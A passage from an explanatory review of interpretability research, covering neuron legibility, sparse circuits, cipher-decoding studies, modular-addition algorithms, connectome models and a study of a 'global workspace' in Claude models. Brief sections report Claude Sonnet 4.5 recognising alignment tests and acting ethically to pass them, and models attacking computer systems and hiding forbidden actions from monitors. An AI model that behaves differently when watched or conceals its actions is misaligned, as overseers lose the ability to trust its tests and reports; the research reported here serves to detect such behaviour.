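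"Hunch" is a fair word for the essay, which is presented as a hypothesis, but less fair for the measurements by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap. Hilton's figure and the estimate of 90 per cent can both be roughly right, because one is about how many neurons have a recognisable main job and the other is about how much of the model's computation anyone can explain.

The two tiny networks described at the start of this reference show how large that gap can be. Their neurons had the same clear labels, but one network detected a difference and the other counted.

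The neuron studies provide some information about how neurons combine. Tigges and colleagues define a mode by a neuron's connections to the parts before and after it, and Arora and colleagues trace circuits through many neurons. Suppose a researcher is studying how a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. If one group of neurons represents Texas, and replacing its activations with those for California changes the answer from Austin to Sacramento, the researcher has learned what the group represents and where it fits in the sequence of steps that leads to the answer.

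Each of these circuits describes one behaviour. Nobody has yet shown how to combine thousands of them into an account of the whole model. The same neuron would appear in many circuits, and the circuits might compete, be active at different times or correct each other. To explain how the model is organised, researchers would have to establish which of these happens and when.

Neurons are also only part of a transformer. Attention heads retrieve the name in the sentences about John and Mary, so labeling every neuron would leave out a central step of that computation.

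Legible neurons still make the bottom-up route easier. Researchers don't have to train a second model, which would introduce errors, and they can test a claim about a part by changing the part itself. This gives them better parts to start from, but they still need to ask what the parts do together.

### Two laboratories change direction

By the time these studies appeared, one of the laboratories that had tried hardest to reverse engineer whole networks had already dropped that as its main goal, and another was about to announce the same. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, says its mechanistic interpretability team had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. The team now picks a concrete problem that matters for safety and measures whether its methods help solve it.

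Their leading example is Anthropic's usual alignment testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 per cent. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction for awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Nanda (2025) cites this in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as a case where a simple method beat complex ones.

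The researchers had to name what they were looking for, but they needed only a very partial understanding of the model. The top-down route succeeded as a way to control a behaviour, but it reveals little about how the model recognises a test or what else depends on that ability.

Google DeepMind's team reached a similar view of when to use each route from its work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them, mainly trying to copy activations more accurately with fewer features, and later concluded that it had learned little from this measure. Detectors built from autoencoder features mostly failed to cope better with unfamiliar data, contrary to the team's expectations. Autoencoders were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs of whether a model knows facts about a particular person. When researchers already know what they want to study, the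 team recommends building a dataset for it instead.

The team also listed obstacles to full reverse engineering. The neuron studies of 2026 give some reason to think that two of them, superposition and the errors of sparse autoencoders, are less serious than they seemed. But networks still compensate for ablations, which makes the results of ablation experiments hard to interpret. Modern models also write long chains of reasoning, use tools and act over many steps, so a complete explanation has to cover far more than one pass through the network. The team still regards ambitious reverse engineering as one reasonable bet among several.

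Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months, along with studies of how models think at several levels of abstraction.

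Lindsey gives practical reasons. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss what a model is planning. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. In both cases, researchers start with an incident or a suspected thought and work towards the mechanism.

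The two teams' changes of direction suggest that the bottom-up route is slow, since both had skilled staff, large budgets and complete access to their own models. The changes are not strong evidence that the route cannot work, because both teams had to consider how soon their research would be useful, and a slow method may still succeed.

### Training a network to have fewer connections

Leo Gao of OpenAI replied to Google DeepMind within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that claims that the programme has failed are exaggerated, and that researchers keep finding simpler and more faithful circuits. Gao compares mechanistic understanding to a debugger, which lets programmers inspect a program's internal state while it runs. Without one, they have to add print statements and infer the fault from scattered clues. Similarly, mechanistic understanding should be most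 valuable when several explanations fit all of a model's outward behaviour.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) changed the network instead of the method for reading it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained language models while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few other parts of the network. Tigges and colleagues measured a different kind of sparsity, the number of neurons active on a token.

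The researchers then chose simple tasks and pruned each model until only the parts needed for the task were left. Suppose the task is to close quoted text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A small circuit could do this with one neuron that detects quotation marks, another that distinguishes single marks from double ones, and an attention head that uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from it. A person can check every step of a circuit with so few connections.

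Gao and colleagues found that the circuits often contained neurons that match natural concepts, joined by a few easily interpreted connections. This is closer to a description of the model's organisation than a list of labels is. The researchers also found that making the weights sparser makes a model less capable. Google DeepMind saw no sign that such methods would become efficient enough to use on the most advanced models. OpenAI calls its project "a very ambitious bet" and expects a long path from these circuits to explaining the complex behaviour of powerful models.

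In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, jacob_drori reproduced the main results but found evidence that the pruned circuits do not match the model's "true computations". A pruned circuit can do the task without being the one the complete model uses, as with the circuits found in networks with planted answers, so researchers also have to test it by intervening on the complete model.

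## Working down from the task to behaviour, algorithm and wiring

Gao and colleagues used a task to decide which parts of a network to keep. Researchers can also use a task to predict something about a system before they look inside it, such as the mistakes it makes, the algorithm it runs or the activity of its cells. Biologists reason this way about animals. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds each year and dig them up months later, while scrub jays depend much less on buried food. Nutcrackers should therefore have better spatial memories than scrub jays, and tests show that they do.

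### Predicting a language model's mistakes

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) use the nutcracker to introduce a similar argument about language models. They describe the problem a model has to solve by its training task, training text and architecture, which for the models they studied are next-word prediction, internet text and a transformer. From that description they predict the mistakes such a model would make, even on tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant.

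The main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". Every coded message has exactly one correct decoding, and the same procedure works for any shift.

The argument starts from Bayes' rule. Finding the most probable output for a given input is equivalent to finding the output that maximises

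P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well a possible answer accounts for the coded message, and P(output) measures how common the answer is as text. If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, so how common the text was would make no difference. When a model has learned the cipher only roughly, the first factor is also above zero for near misses, which gives common text an advantage.

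If a model scores "chanted" as a ten times better match for a coded word than "changed", but "changed" as fifty times more likely in that sentence, it will give "changed" five times the probability of "chanted". GPT-4 made this mistake when decoding a sentence in which people's names "were chanted for security reasons".

McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is probable text, and better on common versions of a task than on rare ones. They expected the probability of the input to matter less, because networks can often handle unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones.

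GPT-4's cipher results fitted these predictions. With a shift of 13, which people use online to hide spoilers, it decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13 per cent when the answer was a jumble such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" With ordinary sentences, it scored 82 per cent for a shift of 1 and 76 per cent for a shift of 3, but only 2 per cent for a shift of 2, although a person who can undo a shift of 3 can also undo a shift of 2. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in C4, a large collection of web text, and GPT-4 scored below 3 per cent on all the others. When it failed on a rare shift, it often produced a famous quotation, once from *Hamlet*. This would be expected if it could not decode the message and fell back on common text.

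A comparison of sorting tasks helps rule out the possibility that the rare versions are inherently harder. Alphabetical order appears about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order in C4, a corpus of web text, and GPT-4 sorted 80 per cent of word lists correctly in alphabetical order but only 32 per cent in reverse. For numbers, descending order appears about 1.5 times as often as ascending order, and GPT-4 scored 80 per cent on descending order and 82 per cent on ascending. GPT-4 therefore had difficulty with a reversed order only where that order was rare.

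Some of the results fit less well. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. Its training text, which OpenAI has not published, may have contained a different mix of shifts. The later journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), covers five models. One, Claude 3, also did well on some rare shifts, which suggests that it had a more general method, though its accuracy still peaked at 13. As predicted, the probability of the input had little effect on most tasks, but it mattered a great deal when models had to give a public figure's birthday, which nobody can work out from a name.

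These predictions were risky, because nobody studying ciphers for their own sake would expect the wording of the answer to matter. Their success is therefore good evidence that the models' origins affect how they handle unrelated tasks, but weaker evidence that next-word prediction in particular is responsible. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models text would probably favour high-probability text, and that any statistical learner would probably do better on common tasks. Their analysis is at Marr's computational level, which does not specify the algorithm, so they do not claim that a model calculates the two factors in the formula.

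### Reasoning models and controlled training

Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to work through problems step by step before answering. The model did about as well on the rare versions of five tasks as on the common ones, but its accuracy at decoding a cipher still rose from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable.

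Differences between versions of a task are hard to detect when a model gets nearly everything right, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. They had o1 sort words that all began with "i", which forced it to compare later letters, and decode ciphers with less probable answers. With these changes, o1 again did better on the common versions. It also used far more text in its hidden reasoning to form acronyms from the second letter of each word than from the first, although it got almost all of both right. The reasoning training had greatly weakened the predicted effects but had not removed them.

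Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, compared real words with nonsense words. They gave GPT-4o 25 messages of each kind for each of several shifts, and it decoded these percentages exactly:

| | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |

Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorised the coded forms of some ordinary words. A preference for probable answers would also produce the gap between the rows, so the table cannot distinguish the two explanations. With only 25 messages in each cell, the small differences between shifts for nonsense words could be due to chance.

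In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) tested for preferences when there is no right answer. They showed three small Gemma and Llama models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random strings give no reason to choose one shift over another, but every model favoured some shifts, and the pattern differed between models. The training task therefore gives a reason to expect some preference but does not determine which one a model will have.

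Models also lean towards familiar text in tasks other than ciphers. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tested models on questions about tables that contradicted well-known facts. On harder questions, accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower for Qwen3.5-9B and 32 lower for a small Gemma 4 model than with tables that matched the facts. In many of the changed answers, the model's explanation shifted from what the table said to real-world facts. Stronger models followed the tables better, but a gap remained. Prompts can also partly make up for the lack of practice. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), a method that has a model write out a strategy for a task helped more with uncommon cipher shifts than with common ones.

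All these studies compare tasks that differ in frequency, but common tasks may differ from rare ones in other ways. To control frequency, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, invented new tasks and mixed them into the training text at chosen rates. They trained language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks.

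They had derived this result from a simplified network that learns several tasks at once and has room for a limited number of features. The value of a feature to such a network is

utility = how often its task occurs × how much the feature helps with that task

The best network of a given size keeps the features with the highest utility. Suppose 85 per cent of examples come from a common task whose three features help by 1, 0.25 and 0.11, and 15 per cent come from a rare task whose main feature helps by 1. Multiplying each feature's help by its task's frequency gives utilities of 0.85, 0.21 and 0.09 for the common task's features and 0.15 for the rare task's main feature. A network with room for two features will not learn the rare task at all, while one with room for three will begin to learn it.

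This experiment is stronger evidence that frequency causes the effect, because the researchers set the frequency themselves. They also found more of the tasks' features inside the larger models, so the prediction held for what the models represent as well as for how they behave. The prediction still depends on both the model's size and the task.

Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, cite the work on ciphers to defend studying language models through their inputs and outputs. They argue that interpretability has so far mostly confirmed hypotheses researchers already had, and that someone who met intelligent aliens would learn things by playing cards with them that they would miss by dissecting them. Behavioural tests did reveal that the probability of an answer affects decoding, which a researcher tracing circuits for correct decoding might never have looked for.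 But a model that has memorised the coded forms of words can make many of the same errors as one that shifts letters imperfectly, so telling them apart requires a prediction about the algorithm.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Many algorithms can do the same task, so top-down researchers usually need a shortcut to get from a task to an algorithm. Zednik describes two such shortcuts, and one is to assume that the brain's processes have the same mathematical form as the description of the behaviour. For example, if people combine evidence as Bayes' rule recommends, researchers would infer that their neurons calculate with probabilities. This assumption can mislead, because exact calculation with Bayes' rule is often too slow for a brain, and other methods give similar answers.

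Researchers may also borrow algorithms from computer science and compare their side effects. Adam Sanborn and colleagues simulated three such algorithms to study how people sort things into categories. The order of the examples affected only one of them in the way it affects people. That is a good reason to prefer it to the other two, but an untested algorithm might fit people's behaviour as well.

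Modular addition is a useful test of how far a task determines the algorithm a network learns, because researchers can train many networks on it and inspect them completely. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reported on a small transformer that added numbers from 0 to 112, with sums starting again at 0 after 112. They trained it on 30 per cent of the possible pairs. It memorised those pairs first and only much later began to answer the rest correctly.

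The researchers worked from the bottom up, analysing the network's weights to discover that it used waves. They checked this explanation by removing frequencies one at a time. Performance got worse only when they removed one of the few frequencies the network relied on.

The method, which researchers call the clock, works like this for 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60, or 2 o'clock. The network cannot turn a clock hand, so it stores the cosine and sine of each angle and multiplies them:

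cosine of the sum = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sine of the sum = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angular distance from that point. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers and a single wave that goes round once, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998 and almost tie with it. The network avoids this by using several waves. On a wave that goes round 52 times, a neighbour scores about −0.97, so only the right answer scores well on every wave.

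Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found networks that add by a different method, which they called the pizza. These networks place the two numbers on the same circle but take the point midway between them instead of multiplying. The table shows four sums that all give 2 on a 12-hour clock.

| Sum | Angles | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30° and 30° | On the edge, at 30° |
| 8 + 6 | 240° and 180° | Most of the way to the edge, at 210° |
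| 9 + 5 | 270° and 150° | Halfway to the edge, at 210° |
| 10 + 4 | 300° and 120° | At the centre |

The directions 30 and 210 degrees are opposite ends of one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the lines cut the circle like a pizza, so the network can identify the answer from the line on which the midpoint falls. The method fails for 10 + 4 because their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. A network can handle this case with another circle on which the numbers go round twice as fast. There, 10 and 4 land on the same point, so their midpoint is on the edge.

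Two networks that always give the right answer can still differ in the scores they give it. A network that uses the pizza method gives the right answer a lower score when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on one of its circles, whereas one that uses the clock method gives it the same score for every pair. Zhong and colleagues used this difference, among others, to tell the two kinds of network apart.

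The architecture strongly affected which method a network learned for the same task. The clock requires multiplication, which attention makes easy. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock, but when Zhong and colleagues fixed attention so that it averaged the inputs, networks learned the pizza. Griffiths and colleagues point out more generally that many solutions fit any set of training data, so a learner's biases have to select one. For example, a learner who sees only that "1, 2 → 3" is valid might next guess "3, 4 → 5", by continuing along the number line, or "3, 4 → 3", by reusing the original symbols.

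In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that the clock and the pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm. They compared it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5 is 14. Each remainder leaves several candidates, and only one fits both. Similarly, each wave in a network narrows the answer to a group of numbers, and only the right answer is in every group. The match is approximate because 113 is prime, so it has no smaller factors to divide by. They also predicted that the number of waves deeper networks need grows only with the logarithm of the number they wrap around at, and confirmed this in experiments.

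This result makes the task partly predictive again. A researcher who thought hard about addition on a circle might have foreseen that networks would combine several coarse clues, but not whether they would multiply or average them. Whether the two networks run "the same algorithm" therefore depends on how much detail "algorithm" includes. Sun and Toneva avoid this problem by always comparing interpretations at a chosen level of detail, because they found that defining equivalence without one has absurd consequences.

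### Testing a proposed algorithm in a large model

Researchers can also write down an algorithm for a task and test whether a large language model uses it. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues did this in 2023 with Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. The task was to say yes if an amount of money fell between two prices and no otherwise.

One way to decide whether $5 lies between $2 and $6 is to check that it is at least $2 and at most $6. Another is to find the midpoint, $4, and check that $5 is no more than $2 away from it. Both methods always give the same answer, so the researchers could not tell from Alpaca's replies which one it used, and they turned to interchange interventions. If an internal state holds the result of the check against $2, replacing it with the state from a run on $1 should change the answer for $5 from yes to no,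 even though $5 is still in range.

The proposal with separate checks for the two limits matched Alpaca's internal states well, and the midpoint proposal much less well. The match held when the researchers changed the prices, reworded the instructions or added irrelevant text. These results are good evidence for the first proposal over the second. Sutter and colleagues later proved that a flexible enough map could have aligned either one with the network, but Wu and colleagues allowed only linear maps, and under that restriction the two did not fit equally well. Alpaca could still use a method that none of the proposals describes.

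Small networks can also supply hypotheses about larger ones. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark tested whether three larger language models add ordinary numbers below 100 with something like the clock. They found that the models represent a number roughly as a point on a helix, a spiral that rises with the size of the number while circling at several speeds, including once every 10 and once every 100. Interventions confirmed that the models use this helix to add. The researchers found components that take in the helices for the two numbers and others that produce the helix for their sum, but could not establish exactly how the models combine them, which is the step where the clock and the pizza differ.

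### Wiring with a task and without one

The wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, published in 1986, leaves out much of what researchers need to explain the worm's behaviour. It shows where the 302 neurons touch but not how strongly they affect each other, and often not whether one excites or inhibits another. It also omits the chemical signals that can travel between neurons outside these connections. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and recorded the others. The signals often differed from the predictions of a model based on the wiring.

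A task can help supply the connection strengths missing from the wiring diagram. Zednik describes how Eduardo Izquierdo and Randall Beer studied the way the worm weaves towards the source of a chemical. They selected a small set of neurons from the diagram that seemed likely to be involved, put them in a simulated body, and used artificial evolution to find connection strengths that steered the body to its target. The resulting networks led to a new hypothesis, that certain neurons let information about the chemical through only at particular moments. The real worm may use different connection strengths from the simulated one, so the hypothesis needs to be tested in living animals.

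Janne Lappalainen and colleagues carried out a much larger test of this approach in 2024. They built a model of the part of the fruit fly's brain that processes visual motion, with about 45,000 neurons of 64 types, and fixed its connections to match those that other researchers had measured with electron microscopes. The microscope images did not show how quickly each type of neuron responds or how strong each type of connection is, which left 734 unknown values. The researchers set these values by training the model to work out how things move in scenes from an animated film, not by training it on recordings from flies.

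They then compared the model's neurons with recordings from 26 earlier studies. The model correctly predicted which cell types respond to increases in brightness and which respond to decreases. It also identified the two types known for detecting the direction of motion, one for bright edges and one for dark edges. The researchers trained 50 versions of the model from different starting values. These did not all reach the same solution, but the versions that did the task better tended to match the recordings better.

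Reproducing the responses of the fly's cells took both the measured wiring and training on the task. Models with the measured wiring but random values for the unknown quantities did not reproduce those responses. Models trained on the same task without the detailed wiring could learn to detect motion, but their neurons did not match the corresponding cells in the fly. In this case, the wiring limited how the system could do the task, and training then set the values that the wiring left open.

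The success of Lappalainen and colleagues' approach may depend on the fly's visual neurons each connecting to relatively few others, since the approach worked better for such networks in their simulations. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied networks with many loops by building a "teacher" and a "student" with identical connections but neurons with different properties. The student often behaved very differently from the teacher, even after training to reproduce some of the teacher's outputs. Training the student to match recordings from a small number of the teacher's neurons was enough to make its other neurons match too. For a brain with many loops, a few well-chosen recordings may therefore be more useful than a better description of the task.

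In other cases, models built from wiring have predicted a good deal without being trained on any task. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated almost the entire brain of a fruit fly, more than 125,000 neurons, using the measured connections and estimates of which neurons excite and which inhibit. All the neurons followed the same simple rule. When the researchers switched on the cells that taste sugar, activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, and most of the model's predictions about which cells are involved proved correct in living flies. But the researchers already knew that flies extend their mouthparts to eat, so they knew which cells to switch on and where to look for the effect, and the wiring supplied the path between them.

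In the mouse, the wiring data cover only a small piece of the brain. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a wiring map of about a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, together with recordings from roughly 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched films. Neurons that respond to similar things connect to each other more often than their positions would explain. This rule links wiring to activity, but it isn't enough to determine what the connected neurons compute.

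### Knowing which task to start from

Lappalainen and colleagues trained their model to detect motion because decades of experiments had shown that the cells they were modelling respond to it. Their method therefore depended on earlier discoveries about the same cells whose activity they predicted. For a less familiar part of the brain, researchers would have to guess the task, because there is no record of what evolution selected for.

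One way to check a guess about the task is to train networks on several tasks and see which network matches the brain best. Aran Nayebi and colleagues did this for the mouse's visual cortex in 2023. Networks trained only to recognise when two altered images came from the same original matched the recordings better than networks trained to name objects in photographs. The researchers concluded that the mouse's visual cortex is a general-purpose system rather than one specialised for recognising objects. The result is good evidence against object naming as the main task, but weaker evidence for a general-purpose system, because a task that nobody tried might match better still, and the shape of the network also affected the match.

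Researchers can describe the same behaviour in different ways. Zednik gives the example of reaching for an object, which a researcher can describe as a choice between targets, each with some probability, or as a smooth path through space. The first description tends to lead researchers to look for neurons that represent probabilities, and the second to look for patterns of activity that change smoothly over time.

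The developers of a language model know what they trained it to do, but that doesn't settle the question either. McCoy and colleagues considered only next-word prediction, because it makes up most of the training, and left later training stages for future work. The results for o1 show how much those stages can matter. Next-word prediction also includes many narrower tasks. Predicting the word after "17 + 34 =" requires arithmetic, while predicting a closing bracket mostly requires keeping track of an opening one.

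Sun and Toneva used their congruity score to look for such narrower tasks in GPT-2. They reasoned that predicting a full stop or a closing bracket depends mainly on grammar, so the model should do it in much the same way as it labels words as nouns or verbs. Across all words and punctuation, the score between next-word prediction and labelling was 0.48. As they had predicted, it was clearly higher for sentence-ending marks and for closing brackets and quotation marks. For articles and prepositions, it was no different from the average. The comparison suggests where a single training task divides into parts that researchers could study separately, but it cannot show what GPT-2 does when it predicts a bracket.

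## Testing a theory of mental organisation inside a language model

Researchers can also begin with a theory of how minds are organised and look for that organisation inside a network. The most direct attempt so far is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026), which tests whether the company's Claude models contain something like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe people think with.

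### The theory and its five properties

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised systems for tasks such as seeing, speaking and moving, which work at the same time and largely in isolation. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all of them. A driver who notices a siren can pull over, mention it to a passenger and work out where it is coming from, because the systems behind these actions all receive the information. The driver does not need such a broadcast to sit upright.

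In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who turned this idea into a theory about neurons, describe two signs of a workspace. One is ignition. About a quarter of a second after someone sees something, the brain's response either dies away or suddenly grows, spreads and sustains itself. The other is a bottleneck, which explains why people concentrating on one task can fail to notice a person dressed as a gorilla.

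Gurnee and colleagues took five properties from research on the information that people can consciously access:

1. People can report it in words.
2. They can deliberately bring it to mind and hold it there.
3. They use it as a step in reasoning.
4. They can use the same information for many different tasks.
5. It is selective, because most of the brain's work goes on without it.

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether a system with these properties would have subjective experience, which is a separate and disputed question. They used only the first property to search for candidate representations inside the models, then tested whether those representations had the other four.

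### Reading an activation as words

To find representations that a model could report, the researchers looked for activations that make it more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. Their method is the Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap also used to translate the outputs of neurons. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on a passage of text and choose a layer and a token. Call the residual stream at that point h.
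2. Calculate how much a tiny change in each number of h would change each number of H, the final layer's vector, at the same token and at every later one. The resulting grid of rates is called a Jacobian matrix.
3. Average these matrices over many tokens in about 1,000 passages, which gives one matrix J for each layer.
4. Multiply any activation from that layer by J, then convert the result into words in the same way that the model converts its final vector into a next token.

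In symbols:

J = average of ∂H/∂h

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here norm rescales the vector, W turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers then read the tokens with the highest probabilities.

The averaging separates a general tendency to say a word from an effect in one context. Suppose a push in one direction raises the score for "red" by 1 in one passage and has no effect in nine others. A push in a second direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.4 in all ten. The averages are 0.1 and 0.4, so the lens associates the second direction with its word much more strongly.

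An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and treats every layer as if it already used the final layer's format. Another method, the tuned lens, is trained to predict the model's eventual output. Gurnee and colleagues compared both with the Jacobian lens on a question that required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The Jacobian lens produced "color", "Mars" and "red", in that order. The logit lens produced fragments such as "vah" in the earlier layers. The tuned lens predicted the answer best, but it was a poor guide to the steps before it because it mostly produced "red" from layer 38 of 100 onwards.

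The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a sum of enough directions could reproduce any activation at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time. They define the J-space as the set of vectors that anyone can make by adding positive amounts of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. For any real activation, the closest such vector is its J-space component:

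activation = J-space component + remainder

This resembles the sum that a sparse autoencoder produces, except that the directions are already paired with words. The same neurons carry both the J-space component and the remainder, so the J-space is not a separate part of the network. In the layers the researchers measured, the component accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in activations.

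The researchers can also use the lens to edit an activation. If the activation contains 3 units of the "spider" direction and 0.2 of the "ant" direction, they swap the two amounts and leave the rest unchanged.

### Report, control and reasoning

The researchers first checked whether the lens finds what they built it to find. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared prominently in the lens just before the model gave that answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

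To test whether the J-space matters more than the rest of an activation, the researchers needed concept vectors that did not come from the lens. They recorded activations just before the model responded to requests such as "Tell me about lightning", and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Only 6 to 7 per cent of a typical vector's variance lay in the J-space. They scaled the parts inside and outside the J-space to the same strength and repeated the swaps with each part across 14 categories, such as countries and animals.

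| What the researchers swapped | How often the new item reached the model's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| Directions taken from the lens | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

When they also stopped the remainder from altering the relevant J-space directions in later layers, its effect fell to zero.

A model can also report a concept that it was not about to output. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 that they might have planted a thought in its activations, and added the "lightning" direction to them while the model processed the question. It did not output "lightning" immediately, but did so when it came to name the thought. In a test of 100 concepts, it named the planted one in most trials.

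To test deliberate control, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first at several layers. When they asked it to calculate 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", although the model wrote only the sentence. A concept appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it than when it was told to think about it, but more often than when it was given no instruction.

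The fruit result is weak evidence of control, because just mentioning a concept could bring it up almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. The arithmetic result is more convincing, since neither "nine" nor "seven" was in the prompt. In another experiment, the researchers changed only the question before a passage. When they asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" or "adj" appeared in the lens at three places in the passage. The word "adjective" did not appear when they asked for the next word, although the model answered with an adjective.

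The best-known experiment, on reasoning, used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed to 6. They tried similar swaps on 50 questions that each required an unstated intermediate step. The answer changed as intended in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

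Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the numbers directly, which suggests that the model worked out the animal first. If the direction for "spider" already contained part of the direction for "8", and this explained the effect, both swaps should work at the same depth. The steps of some longer calculations also appeared in the right order. As Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 highest at first, then 42 and finally 49.

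The researchers again built vectors for the intermediate concepts without the lens, this time by averaging activations from prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. Swapping the vectors' J-space components changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of 90 questions, compared with 28 per cent when the researchers swapped the remainders. The success rate for the remainders fell to 6 per cent when the intermediate concept's J-space directions were held at their original values. The remainders contained most of the variance, so a signal's size was a poor guide to its effect on the answer.

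### Reuse and selectivity

If many parts of the model read the same representation, one edit should change the answers to several questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of swapping "France" for "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language, continent and currency. The answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan.

The swap worked less reliably when Gurnee and colleagues tested it systematically, using 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. It worked in 76 of 192 trials (40 per cent), and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that the lens does not find. The trials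 therefore show that some of the model's concepts are reusable, but not that all of them are.

To test selectivity, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish without naming the language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
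| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether another language interrupts the passage | Yes | Yes |

Results on eight passages followed this pattern. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often regardless of the type of task, so the experiment separates information that is present from information the model uses, as Hu and colleagues recommend.

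Sometimes the information did not appear in the lens until a task required it. Language models track the length of a line and use it to place line breaks. While Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage, no line lengths appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the model answered 46. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke lines when it continued the passage.

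The researchers also suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten strongest lens directions at every token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice questions, pick the odd one out, copy answers from a passage, and judge grammar and sentiment. With the heaviest suppression, its score on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. It also did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at decoding shift ciphers, completing analogies, recalling trivia, summarising, translating and writing sonnets. Its performance on mathematical problems fell much less when it wrote out its working, probably because the written steps partly replaced the J-space.

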